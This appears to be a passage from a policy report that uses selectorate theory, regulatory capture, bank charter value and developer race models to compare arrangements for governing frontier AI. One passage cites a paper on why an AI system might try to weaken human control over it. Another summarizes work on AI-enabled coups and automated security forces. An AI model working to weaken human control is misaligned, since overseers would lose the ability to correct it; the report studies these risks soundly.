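So a rule close to a simple majority provides the most safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues speculate that this is why systems requiring very large majorities are rare. But the result depends on the leader staying in office by default. If the leader's term ran out and reappointment also took 190 votes, four loyal states could not keep the leader in office.

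### Who would want a larger coalition

The theory also predicts who will support a change in the rules. Leaders prefer a small winning coalition (W) and a large selectorate (S), because they can then keep supporters loyal with fewer rewards and replace them easily. People outside the coalition get only the public goods, so they want a larger W and a smaller S.

Enlarging the coalition hurts its members by spreading private benefits more thinly, but helps them by weakening loyalty and forcing the leader to spend more. In the illustration with S = 100, a member's benefit falls from 3.7 when W is 3 to a low of 2.9 when W is about 17, then rises to 3.0 when W is 50. An outsider's benefit rises throughout, from 0.8 to 2.5. A founding group of three would therefore be worse off at any larger size up to 50, even though everyone else would gain. A group that had already reached 17 would have reason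 to keep growing.

### Published work on coalitions and AI

Searches in October 2026 found no published work that uses selectorate theory to compare arrangements for governing AI. The closest was *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a paper on why an AI system might try to weaken human control over it. The paper mentions the theory only as an analogy. Applying the model to the six types therefore extrapolates from a theory about countries.

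Several writers argue separately that AI itself could reduce the number of people a ruler needs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, notes that even dictators now depend on other people to fight and administer for them. It argues that leaders could replace these soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, which might let a very small group, or one person, seize power even in an established democracy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a dictator could use automated police and soldiers to put down uprisings.

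*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) identifies two checks on governments that would disappear as they automated their security forces. Police and soldiers can overthrow a government that mistreats them or the people they come from, and they can refuse particular orders. AI might also let a state predict protests and stop them before they had any effect.

These works examine how AI affects W. If they are right, AI could also affect the supply of safety through the link between W and safety that this section examines. A government that could rule with fewer supporters would have less reason to supply any public good, including safety, and would have to please fewer people than its constitution suggests.

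### Who the leader is in each arrangement

Applying the model requires identifying who divides the budget and who could remove that person. The group with that power can be very different from the arrangement's membership. A body with 190 member states has a small winning coalition (W) if three large donors can force out its director. A licensed company belongs to the coalition only if the regulator needs its support. W can also differ from the number of votes needed to adopt a safety standard.

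The table gives one plausible reading of each type. The numbers of developers, legislators and clients are invented for illustration, and a is again 0.3.

| Arrangement | Leader | Selectorate (S) | Winning coalition (W) | Predicted share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government licensing developers | Head of the agency | A 21-member legislative committee | 11 members | 50% |
| Agreement among developers | Director of a joint body | 5 developers | 3 developers | 21% |
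| Authorised private certifiers | A certifier's chief executive | Developers that might hire it | 3 large clients | 21% |
| Small group of leading states | Chair of the group | 5 states | 3 states | 21% |
| One joint project | Project director | The US president | The US president | 8% |
| Broad multilateral body | Director-general | 193 states | 97 states | 90% |

A licensing agency is hard to place in the model because several parties have power over the person who runs it. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a programme as significant as comprehensive licensing should almost never come from the US executive without some input from Congress. Congress would therefore help design the agency, but the president might still appoint and dismiss its head. If the head answers to the president alone, W is 1 and the predicted share falls to 8%, but this is misleading because the president also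 has to win elections. It makes more sense to treat the president as the leader and the voters as the selectorate. The formula then gives a share above 99%. No real government comes close to that, but the prediction that safety would do better than under a small coalition still makes sense.

The licensed developers are a third possibility. They have no formal vote, but they may have information the agency needs, money to lobby the politicians who oversee it, and well-paid jobs to offer its staff. If the head needed the support of three out of five developers to stay in office, the share would be 21%, and much of the remaining effort would go into protecting the developers' licence rents. This is how the model represents regulatory capture. Two agencies with identical licensing laws could therefore behave very differently, depending on whose support their heads need.

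An agreement among developers may have no leader. At Seoul, companies made promises about their own conduct but gave no one a common budget to divide, so the model doesn't apply. It could apply inside each company, where a chief executive answers to a board. If four of seven directors could keep the chief executive in office, the predicted share would be 26%. A joint body with a director and a budget would fit the model better. The model predicts that the director would favor services for the companies whose votes mattered, such as early warnings of attacks, over safety work that mainly helped outsiders.

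The model fits private certifiers worst. A developer that dislikes its certifier takes its business elsewhere instead of voting for a new chief executive, and the certifier can carry on with its other clients. There is also no single challenger, since several certifiers can operate at once. The model's closest prediction is that a certifier dependent on three large clients will compete for them by being lenient, a private benefit that costs it almost nothing. Ball's government commission is meant to prevent this. The commission has its own leader and selectorate, the latter probably in the legislature, so the outcome depends partly on whether its head can anger the leading developers by revoking a certifier's licence and still keep the job.

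The five key members of Belfield's chip agreement would be a small coalition even if each had an equal vote. The model predicts that they would spend much of their effort on members' access to chips and their lead in AI. States outside the group, like people without a vote, would receive whatever safety the members produce for themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that democracies coordinate regulation, share chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* makes the related objection that this is a closed group of states facing risks that don't stop at its borders, and that universal membership is only a longer-term aspiration.

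The model gives a reason to doubt that such a group would admit more states. Suppose a group of five states that decides by majority grew to nine, so that W rose from 3 to 5, while the budget stayed at 100. Each existing coalition member would lose about 17% of its benefit, while states outside the coalition would gain about 22%. The existing members would break even only if the newcomers increased the budget by about 44%. Rich states, or states with an essential part of the chip supply chain, might contribute that much. Poor states probably would not, even if they had as much to lose from a catastrophe.

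Each government in the group also answers to people at home. A democratic government might press for safety because its voters want it, even though the group's own rules reward private benefits. The model cannot show which pressure would be stronger, because it treats each member as a single person with the same tastes and influence as the others. Equal influence is a particularly poor assumption here, since the other members could hardly outvote the United States or Taiwan on chips.

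The same difficulty arises with a joint project. In Belfield's version, the US government decides and the allies can complain or leave. The allies are therefore outside the selectorate, but the project needs their money and chips, so the leader has to give them enough to stay. The table's 8% for the director assumes that only the president matters. If the president is the leader instead, American voters are the selectorate, and the model predicts more safety, though aimed at American voters' interests.

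A project that produces safety can also provide private benefits. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make this point about national defence, which protects everyone but also enriches contractors. The amount of private benefit depends on whether the government awards contracts by open bidding or gives them to friends regardless of quality or cost. A joint AI project would face the same choice when buying chips, data centres and security, and open bidding would leave its leader with fewer favours to hand out.

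The leader and selectorate of a broad multilateral body are easy to imagine. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes increasingly contentious elections for the leadership of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose work includes internet regulation. If 193 states elected a director-general by simple majority, the predicted share for safety would be 90%, the highest in the table. If a 35-member council actually made the choice by majority, W would be 18 and the share would fall to 62%. If any three of the largest funders could keep the director in office, the share would be 21%.

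A body's task also affects how easily its director can win support by handing out private benefits. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes seven models, each with a different function. An organisation that distributes chips or access to AI has many private benefits to give to friendly states. A scientific panel has little to offer except its findings and a few appointments, so its director could not easily win support this way, even if only a few members had to be pleased.

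## Where the model's assumptions about private benefits fail

The winning-coalition model favours broad bodies because it assumes that private benefits come out of the leader's budget, cost more with each added supporter, and have nothing to do with safety. Those assumptions suit a government that rewards its supporters with jobs and contracts. In AI, the most valuable private benefits may be early access to a model or a licence to sell one, and neither quite fits the assumptions. Developers can also earn money from some kinds of safety, and a catastrophe could harm the leader's supporters along with everyone else.

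### Access to a model need not thin out

In the original model, a leader who promises a benefit of z to each of W supporters has to pay Wz. This holds for money and chips, because a chip in one country's data centre is not available to another country. But once a developer has trained an AI model, giving 97 governments access may cost little more than giving three governments access.

Suppose that z costs the same for any W. The budget becomes x + z = R. A further unit of money now adds a/(2√x) to each member's benefit if the leader spends it on safety, and 1/(2√z) if it goes on access. These are equal when x = a²z, so safety's share of spending is

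a²/(1 + a²).

The share no longer depends on the size of the coalition, so with a = 0.3 it is 8% however broad the body is. The broad multilateral body, which gets 90% under the original formula, would do no better than a joint project whose director answers only to a president.

Supporters would also have more to lose by defecting. With 10 supporters in a selectorate of 100, and the same patience as before, the leader would keep about 70 of a budget of 100 instead of 54, and spend between 2 and 3 on safety instead of 22. Opening the model to everyone outside the coalition would cost the leader nothing extra, but then nobody would fear losing access, so a leader who wants loyalty has a reason to restrict it.

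A defender of the original model can answer that access is never quite free, because every user takes up computing power. Suppose the cost of giving each member z grows with W to the power k, where k = 1 is the original model and k = 0 is free sharing. The shares for a = 0.3 are then:

| Cost of private benefits | W = 3 | W = 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Same for any W (k = 0) | 8% | 8% |
| Grows with the square root of W (k = 0.5) | 13% | 47% |
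| Grows in proportion to W (k = 1) | 21% | 90% |

A broad body keeps a good part of its advantage in the middle case, where doubling the coalition raises the cost by 41%.

Access may also lose value as more parties get it. A government that sees a new AI model three months before its rivals can use the time to fix weaknesses in its own computer networks or look for weaknesses in its rivals' networks. If all 193 members of the United Nations see the model on the same day, none of them has this advantage. When the value of access falls in proportion to the number of holders, each member gets √(z/W) instead of √z, and the best division is the same as in the original model, even though sharing costs nothing.

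The original model's assumption that private benefits shrink as the body grows holds for states that want frontier AI to gain a lead over others. But a state that wants it for hospitals loses little when its neighbours have it too, so a body that distributes such access can grow without becoming any more interested in safety.

### The coalition lives with the hazard too

A dictator's supporters can often escape the effects of bad government by using private clinics when public hospitals fail and sending their children abroad when public schools fail. They could not escape a shared hazard from frontier AI in this way.

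A shared hazard raises the weight that members give to safety, which is a in the formula. Raising a from 0.3 to 1 increases the share that a coalition of 3 spends on safety from 21% to 75%. With a at 0.3, it would take a coalition of 33 to reach the same share. Because the formula squares a, doubling members' concern has the same effect as quadrupling their number. Persuading three governments that they are in danger could therefore do more for safety than admitting several more to the coalition.

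The best defence of the model is that members who fear a catastrophe may still accept too much risk, because they compare it with gains that only they receive. Suppose a new AI system would bring a coalition a gain of 300 but might cause a catastrophe that each member would regard as a loss of 1,000. Three members would each receive 100 and accept a risk of up to 10%, while a hundred members would each receive 3 and accept only up to 0.3%. People outside the coalition would bear the same risk and receive nothing. Shared hazard makes a small coalition more careful than the original model predicts, but it may still be much less careful than a large one. This defence holds only if the gain is divisible. If each member gained 100 from access to the system whatever the coalition's size, small and large coalitions would accept the same 10% risk.

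Members also have to believe in the danger. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda on how AI might cause human extinction, quotes Matheny on why people neglect such risks. People are bad at estimating the probability of unprecedented events, and policymakers seldom plan beyond the current administration. So *a* may stay low even when the hazard is shared.

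Critch and Krueger give another reason to include more groups, one that doesn't depend on a leader or a budget. They imagine two groups, such as states or companies, each willing to expose the public to some risk to pursue its own aims. A catastrophe would hurt both. If both help govern the AI system, public safety is "doubly represented", while each group's own aim has only one advocate.

Suppose every group gives half of its weight to safety and half to an aim of its own. A group in sole charge weighs the two equally. If five groups with different aims have an equal say, safety still has half of the total weight but each aim has only a tenth, so safety outweighs any one aim by five to one. The argument fails if the groups share the same risky aim, such as five allies that all want to beat the same rival, because that aim then has as much weight as safety.

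The paper itself acknowledges that more participants make decisions more complicated, and that when a problem concerns everybody, each may leave it to someone else. Institutions that work closely together can also fall into groupthink or use their joint power against the public. One of the paper's suggestions is to let each member of a diverse committee start a shutdown of a dangerous system. This would prevent the majority from overruling a member who had noticed a real danger, but it would also produce false alarms. If each of 20 members had an independent 2% chance of mistakenly shutting the system down in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

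### Some safety pays its supplier

One activity can produce both a public good, such as safety, and private benefits. Economists call the two results joint products, and Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler analysed such cases in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (1984). The winning-coalition model, however, treats safety and private benefits as separate. The usual case for public action makes a similar division. As Blomquist and colleagues put it, the benefits of AI safety are public while its costs fall on the company.

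Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 10 and is worth 30 to the world, including 2 to the developer. The developer won't install it. If the safeguard also makes the product reliable enough to bring in 9 of extra profit, the developer receives 11 and installs it without any regulator. But the developer still ignores the benefit to others. If a better version would cost 5 more and be worth 20 more to the world, but only 3 more to the developer, the developer will choose the original version.

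Frontier developers can earn private returns on safety in at least four ways. Customers pay for reliability, since a company needs the AI system that handles its accounts to follow instructions. A good reputation attracts customers and staff, though a developer shares part of this return with its rivals, because one company's accident can make the public distrust them all. A careful developer may also pay less for insurance, and it is less likely to lose a lawsuit.

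Insurance and lawsuits reward safety only if somebody can put a price on the risk. Ball describes how American liability law became so unpredictable by the 1980s that makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment could not afford insurance or could not buy it at all. He adds that courts award very different sums for similar harms, and that most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so other companies learn little from them. A frontier developer would face similar uncertainty about a kind of accident that has never happened.

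Liability also gives companies the weakest incentive to prevent the largest harms. If a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. A company that considered only its legal liability would therefore spend at most $1 billion on a safeguard that eliminated the risk, a tenth of the damage the safeguard would be expected to prevent.

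Ball's scheme of private certifiers creates a new joint product by rewarding certified developers with protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. But the protection also removes an existing reward, since reducing misuse further no longer helps a certified developer avoid such lawsuits. The developer now benefits by satisfying the certifier, so the scheme's value for safety depends on whether the standards cover the harms that matter. Ball's certifiers would concentrate on physical injury and property loss because the lawsuits concern those harms. If lawmakers also wanted certifiers to address algorithmic bias, he thinks they should offer protection from liability under civil rights law in exchange.

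Slowing development, publishing incident reports and protecting third parties beyond what the law requires bring almost no private return. Insurers and courts also don't reward precautions against a catastrophe that would destroy the insurers and courts themselves. Public-goods theory predicts that most of these measures will be scarce, so the winning-coalition model remains useful for them. Reliability and ordinary product safety can bring private returns under any of the six arrangements, and the size of the deciding group matters less for them.

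### Licence rents and capture

In the model, a leader rewards supporters from a fixed budget. But a regulator that licenses AI developers can reward them without spending anything, because the extra profit from holding a licence comes from customers, who pay higher prices.

This idea is central to *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971), which examines why industries want regulation. Stigler argues that American oil refiners wanted quotas on imported oil instead of a cash subsidy because they would have had to share the cash with every new company that entered the business. He estimates that the quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, while $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry equally well. He concludes that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

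His examples come from several industries. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Federal deposit insurers had reduced the entry of new banks by 60%. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies kept falling even though freight grew enormously and more than 5,000 applicants a year sought certificates.

Licence rents give members even more reason to keep the group small than the original model suggests. When five parties share a fixed budget instead of three, each share falls by 40%. Licensing more companies reduces each one's profit further, because competition also shrinks the total. In the simplest textbook model, where identical companies compete by choosing how much to sell, each company's profit is proportional to 1/(n + 1)², where n is the number of companies. Going from three companies to five therefore cuts each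 one's profit by 56%. This gives licensed developers a strong reason to oppose new licences, whether or not the newcomers are safe.

Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists this sweeping claim as the first of five weaknesses in his article. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that people now identify the article with "regulatory capture", though it never uses the phrase. Stigler also noted limits on what an industry can get. Small companies receive more than their size would justify. For example, the smallest refiners got quotas worth 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest got 3.8%. Official procedures also cause costly delays, and powerful outsiders take part in the decisions.

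Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version, defended by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can improve safety on balance and still favour large, established companies. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and big companies can bear the expense more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010 were written to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Licensing frontier AI could have the same effect even if nobody intended it to favour the leading developers.

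### How much influence the AI industry has

AI has several of the features that make regulatory capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, a regulator that knows less than the companies, and resources concentrated in a few hands. Companies in a concentrated industry also care more about each rule than the average citizen does and can spend more on changing it.

Recent studies find plenty of industry influence, but they cannot measure how much it changes the rules. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts, of whom 15 named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy, and 10 named influence over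 academic research. These are informed opinions from a small group, and they don't show that attempts at influence succeeded.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the possible methods of regulatory capture into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate or to get around existing law. The companies' most common justifications included claims that regulation stifles innovation and that national interest requires light regulation. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure the extent of capture, and a count from news stories also depends on what journalists choose to report.

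*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that written comments alone let industry capture US regulators through information. US agencies ask the public for comments before they make many rules, and critics suspect that companies overwhelm the agencies with technical material. The study analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses.

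That finding doesn't rule out industry influence through other channels. Trade associations, which typically represent companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may be submitting some of their evidence through them. Tran and colleagues also point out that companies have a large advantage in lobbying, testimony and the media. And citation counts don't show which comments an agency followed.

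The evidence doesn't fit neatly with Stigler's view that industries seek regulation to keep competitors out. The experts in the interview study mainly feared that AI companies would obtain weak rules or none. Ball observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries more that other groups, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, might use a central AI regulator to hold back products that threaten their jobs. If AI companies prefer to avoid rules, capture will weaken safety without creating much licence rent. But if the government introduces licences anyway, the holders may then have a reason to defend them.

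Private certifiers could make capture easier or harder. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which inspired Ball's proposal, warns that private regulators competing for AI companies as clients might help them cheat on the government's goals. It also describes an advantage, which is that a government could watch five or ten regulators instead of perhaps a thousand companies. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would resist capture better than one public regulator, but it doesn't include capture in its formal model. It adds that if being first to market is very valuable, companies may be able to offer regulators more than any government incentive is worth.

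### When a valuable licence makes its holder careful

Research on banks presents licence rents more favourably, as a reason to avoid risk. A bank's charter is its permission to operate, and its charter value is the profit it can expect from keeping that permission, which it loses if it fails. Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that stronger competition had reduced the value of American bank charters and so encouraged banks to take more risk. He found that large banks with more market power held more capital relative to their assets and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that investors thought them safer.

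Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz set out the mechanism in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000). A bank can choose a prudent investment or a gamble that pays more if it succeeds. The bank stays prudent when the extra profit from gambling is less than the chance of failure times the future profits it would lose by failing. They argued that capital requirements alone were an inefficient way to prevent gambling, and that limits on deposit interest rates would help by protecting those future profits, known as the bank's charter value.

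The same reasoning gives a condition for AI developers. Let G be the gain from cutting safety, V the value of the licence, and q the chance that the regulator detects the shortcut and revokes the licence. The developer complies if

qV > G.

If a developer has a licence worth $50 billion and a 10% chance of losing it for taking a shortcut, the expected loss is $5 billion, so the licence deters shortcuts worth up to $5 billion. If competition reduced the licence's value to $5 billion, it would deter only shortcuts worth up to $500 million. The regulator could restore the original deterrent by detecting every violation, which is probably impossible.

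A licence that brings in $5 billion a year indefinitely is worth $50 billion to a company that discounts future profits at 10% a year. If the company expects the arrangement to last only three years, the licence is worth about $12 billion and deters shortcuts worth up to about $1.2 billion. Charter value is therefore a weak deterrent when companies expect the rules to change soon, and it is weaker still when a large prize for being first raises G.

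The government must also be willing to revoke the licence. If it would do so in only half of the cases it detected, a 10% chance of detection would become a 5% chance of loss, and the deterrent would fall from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. A sole developer has the most valuable licence, but the government may depend on that developer for defence or public services and be unable to shut it down. With five developers, each licence is worth less, but the threat to revoke one is more credible.

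A developer can protect the rents from a $50 billion licence by behaving safely, as charter-value theory predicts, or by making sure that nobody detects or punishes unsafe behaviour, as capture theory predicts. For a company that cuts corners, reducing the chance of losing the licence from 10% to 9% is worth $500 million, so it could profitably spend up to that amount on lobbying to achieve the reduction. Rents therefore encourage care only if the licence holder can't influence q.

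An arrangement could protect q by separating inspectors from the people who grant licences, paying inspectors from a source the developers don't control, or letting outside researchers report violations. The winning-coalition model helps predict whether such protections will last. They probably won't if the head of the agency needs the support of three licensed developers. But if the head answers to a legislature whose members fear how voters would react to an accident, the same licence rents may make developers more careful.

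Even then, the licence protects outsiders only indirectly. A bank that fails loses its charter even if nobody was monitoring it, whereas an AI developer keeps its licence if nobody can trace the damage its model causes.

### Whom the delegates answer to

The high score for a broad multilateral body depends on its members caring about safety as the public would. But delegates represent governments, and in a body of 193 states, many of those governments could depend on small winning coalitions of generals, officials or owners of technology companies.

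The public's concern for safety may weaken as it passes up the chain of responsibility. A citizen can influence a government, which instructs a ministry, which instructs a delegate, who helps to choose the director-general. If 80% of that concern survives each of these four steps, 0.8⁴, or 41%, reaches the director-general. If the public's weight on safety is 0.3, the director-general then acts on a weight of about 0.12, and the predicted share for safety with 97 supporters falls from 90% to 59%. The 80% is invented, but a few modest losses would remove much of the advantage of breadth. A national regulator answers to voters through fewer steps.

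A government's vote is also cheaper to buy when the government depends on few supporters at home. Suppose an outside company or state wants to weaken a safety standard and must offer $100,000 to each person whose support a government needs. A government that needs ten supporters would cost $1 million, and 97 such governments would cost $97 million, which a company that expects to save $5 billion could afford. If each government needed a million supporters, the total would be $9.7 trillion. Real influence is rarely this direct, and the example is not statistical evidence of vote buying in international bodies, but it shows why the number of member states is a poor measure of how hard they are to influence.

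The model addresses part of this problem. It treats each delegate as one person, so if every delegate had to satisfy ten supporters at home, the effective coalition would be 970 people, private benefits would become more expensive for the director-general, and the predicted share for safety would rise to 99%. But the model leaves out outside buyers, whose money does not come from the body's budget. Having delegates from many governments still gives some protection, because they may want different favours while a shared hazard threatens all of them. Critch and Krueger's argument about repeated representation therefore applies here too.

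Having 27 member states did not prevent industry from influencing the European Union's AI rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act relies on self-regulation more heavily than earlier product laws and leaves AI providers considerable freedom to interpret their duties. A few companies also had an unusual influence on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the EU used because its normal process for setting standards was too slow for the Act's timetable. According to Birhane and colleagues, successive drafts of the code grew weaker until protections for human rights became optional. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since companies brought knowledge that officials lacked.

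### What this means for narrow and broad arrangements

Shared hazard favours narrow arrangements, because a few endangered governments may provide a good deal of safety without waiting for others. Charter value also favours them if the regulator is independent and willing to revoke a licence. The weak link between delegates and the public favours only those narrow arrangements whose leaders answer to a large electorate at home.

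The risk of capture is a reason to prefer arrangements with broader membership. Rents from licences give a small group more private benefits than it could buy with its own budget, and more reason to keep others out. Including groups with different aims also helps, because safety is the concern they share.

Non-rival access and joint products favour neither broad nor narrow bodies. Where access to a model costs the same for any number of members and gives nobody a lead, a broad body loses its advantage over a narrow one, but the narrow one becomes no safer. Where developers profit from safety, they will provide some of it under every arrangement, but somebody will still need to require or fund restraint on speed, open incident reports and protection for strangers.

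## Models of competing developers

A valuable licence deters a developer from cutting safety only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. Much of that gain depends on rivals. A developer that skips months of testing may reach the market first, while part of the added danger falls on its competitors and everyone else. Researchers have modelled this problem since at least 2016, and several new models appeared in 2026. In these models, each developer decides for itself, with no director to keep in office and no common budget to divide. The modeller can vary the number of developers, their speed or the winner's prize.

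### Why a developer gives up safety for speed

An early model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. If e is 0.8, a rival's victory is 80% as bad for a team as a disaster.

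When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader has to worry about the team in second place. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth just under s − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team is content to lose when

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead, Δ, is at least e. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.8, the safety level is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. The leader would prefer to be safer, but then the second team could win by being less safe.

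Adding teams raises the risk because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and μ, the average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). When μ is below e, the average risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). With μ at 0.5 and e at 1, the average risk is 83% for two teams and 92% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about one's position in the race can increase the risk. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study states racing for a dangerous military technology and find that information about rivals has two opposing effects. The formula above shows how this can happen, since a leader can increase safety if it learns its rivals are far behind but has to reduce it if it learns they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually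 more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

### How many developers to license

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how the number of competing firms affects safety. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita is not the Bruce Bueno de Mesquita of selectorate theory.) Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift them from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

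The model also has a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they expect to lose but race anyway. A simplified example shows why. Suppose n equal firms race for a prize of 100, which one of them wins with a probability of 80%. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs every firm 50. Each firm's expected payoff is

80/n − 10,

which is positive for fewer than eight firms and negative for more than eight. But a firm that quits still faces the expected loss of 10 from the others' race, and it gives up its chance of the prize. So it stays. In the full model the risk also rises as firms enter.

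Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, they can also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because firms have room to work on safety as well as speed, but above that size they increase the risk. This complicates proposals to restrict access to computing power. Dziuda suggests that policymakers might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work.

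In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) also finds that more developers mean more risk. In the model, each developer keeps its own computing power when others enter, so the industry's total computing power grows. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, which makes AI models more powerful.

| Racing developers | Share spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
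|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95%, the maximum | 81% |

These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each newcomer adds its own hazard, developers may do less research as others enter. Even then, total risk rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

All three models therefore support a cap on the number of licences, though they leave out its drawbacks, such as higher prices and regulatory capture. The biggest reduction in Gan's table comes from cutting the number of developers from three to two.

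### What a common rule would change

A government could instead set one speed limit for all developers without changing their number. To estimate the effect, Gan models the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, developers divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, with safety research fixed at 5%.

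Delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, which makes all later models less dangerous, but it also means a developer spends more months with each dangerous model. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. In his main case, V is positive and rises with the speed of development, so delay reduces hazard most when developers are moving fast.

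Under a common rule all developers finish at the same time, so delay doesn't change anyone's chance of winning the prize. It only postpones profits, a loss that Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The best common rule therefore slows the industry until V has fallen to 0.25%.

A developer acting alone requires a much larger benefit before it accepts a month's delay. With N developers, it counts only 1/N of the harm its speed does to the industry, because the rest falls on its rivals. It also gives up some of its chance of winning. Let r be the monthly cost of delay, π the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, and κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning. The developer accepts another month of delay if

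V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the figure for a common rule. Of the total, 0.25% is the ordinary loss from delay, 0.5% is the hazard externality that arises because each developer ignores the danger to its rivals, and 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

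| Case | Share spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The best common rule would almost stop capability research, and few governments would accept that. The option in the last row may be more realistic, and it would still remove more than a third of the risk. The best common rule maximises only the developers' joint profits. Counting everyone else's losses in a catastrophe would favour a stricter rule, while counting the benefits customers lose through delay would favour a looser one.

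### The contest or the hazard externality?

Removing the contest lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. But this share depends on which change comes first. If developers first count all the danger their own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders.

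The order matters because the two causes strengthen each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large. Neither cause alone would make developers race at close to 50%.

A government could concentrate on shrinking the winner's prize if the contest causes most of the harm, or on holding developers liable for the danger they create if the hazard externality causes more. When Gan lowers the risk of a full-speed race from 75% to 25%, the contest's average share of the harm falls from 65% to 44%, so liability becomes relatively more important.

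### Safety spending without a speed limit

Governments might prefer to require more safety research without limiting speed. Gan tests this by raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75.0% to 53.6%, because developers use some of the extra safety to go faster. Their capability research rises from 50% to 75% of computing power, the most that the larger safety share allows. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1%.

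More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge and developers kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66%. In the cases with more productive research that Gan examines, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

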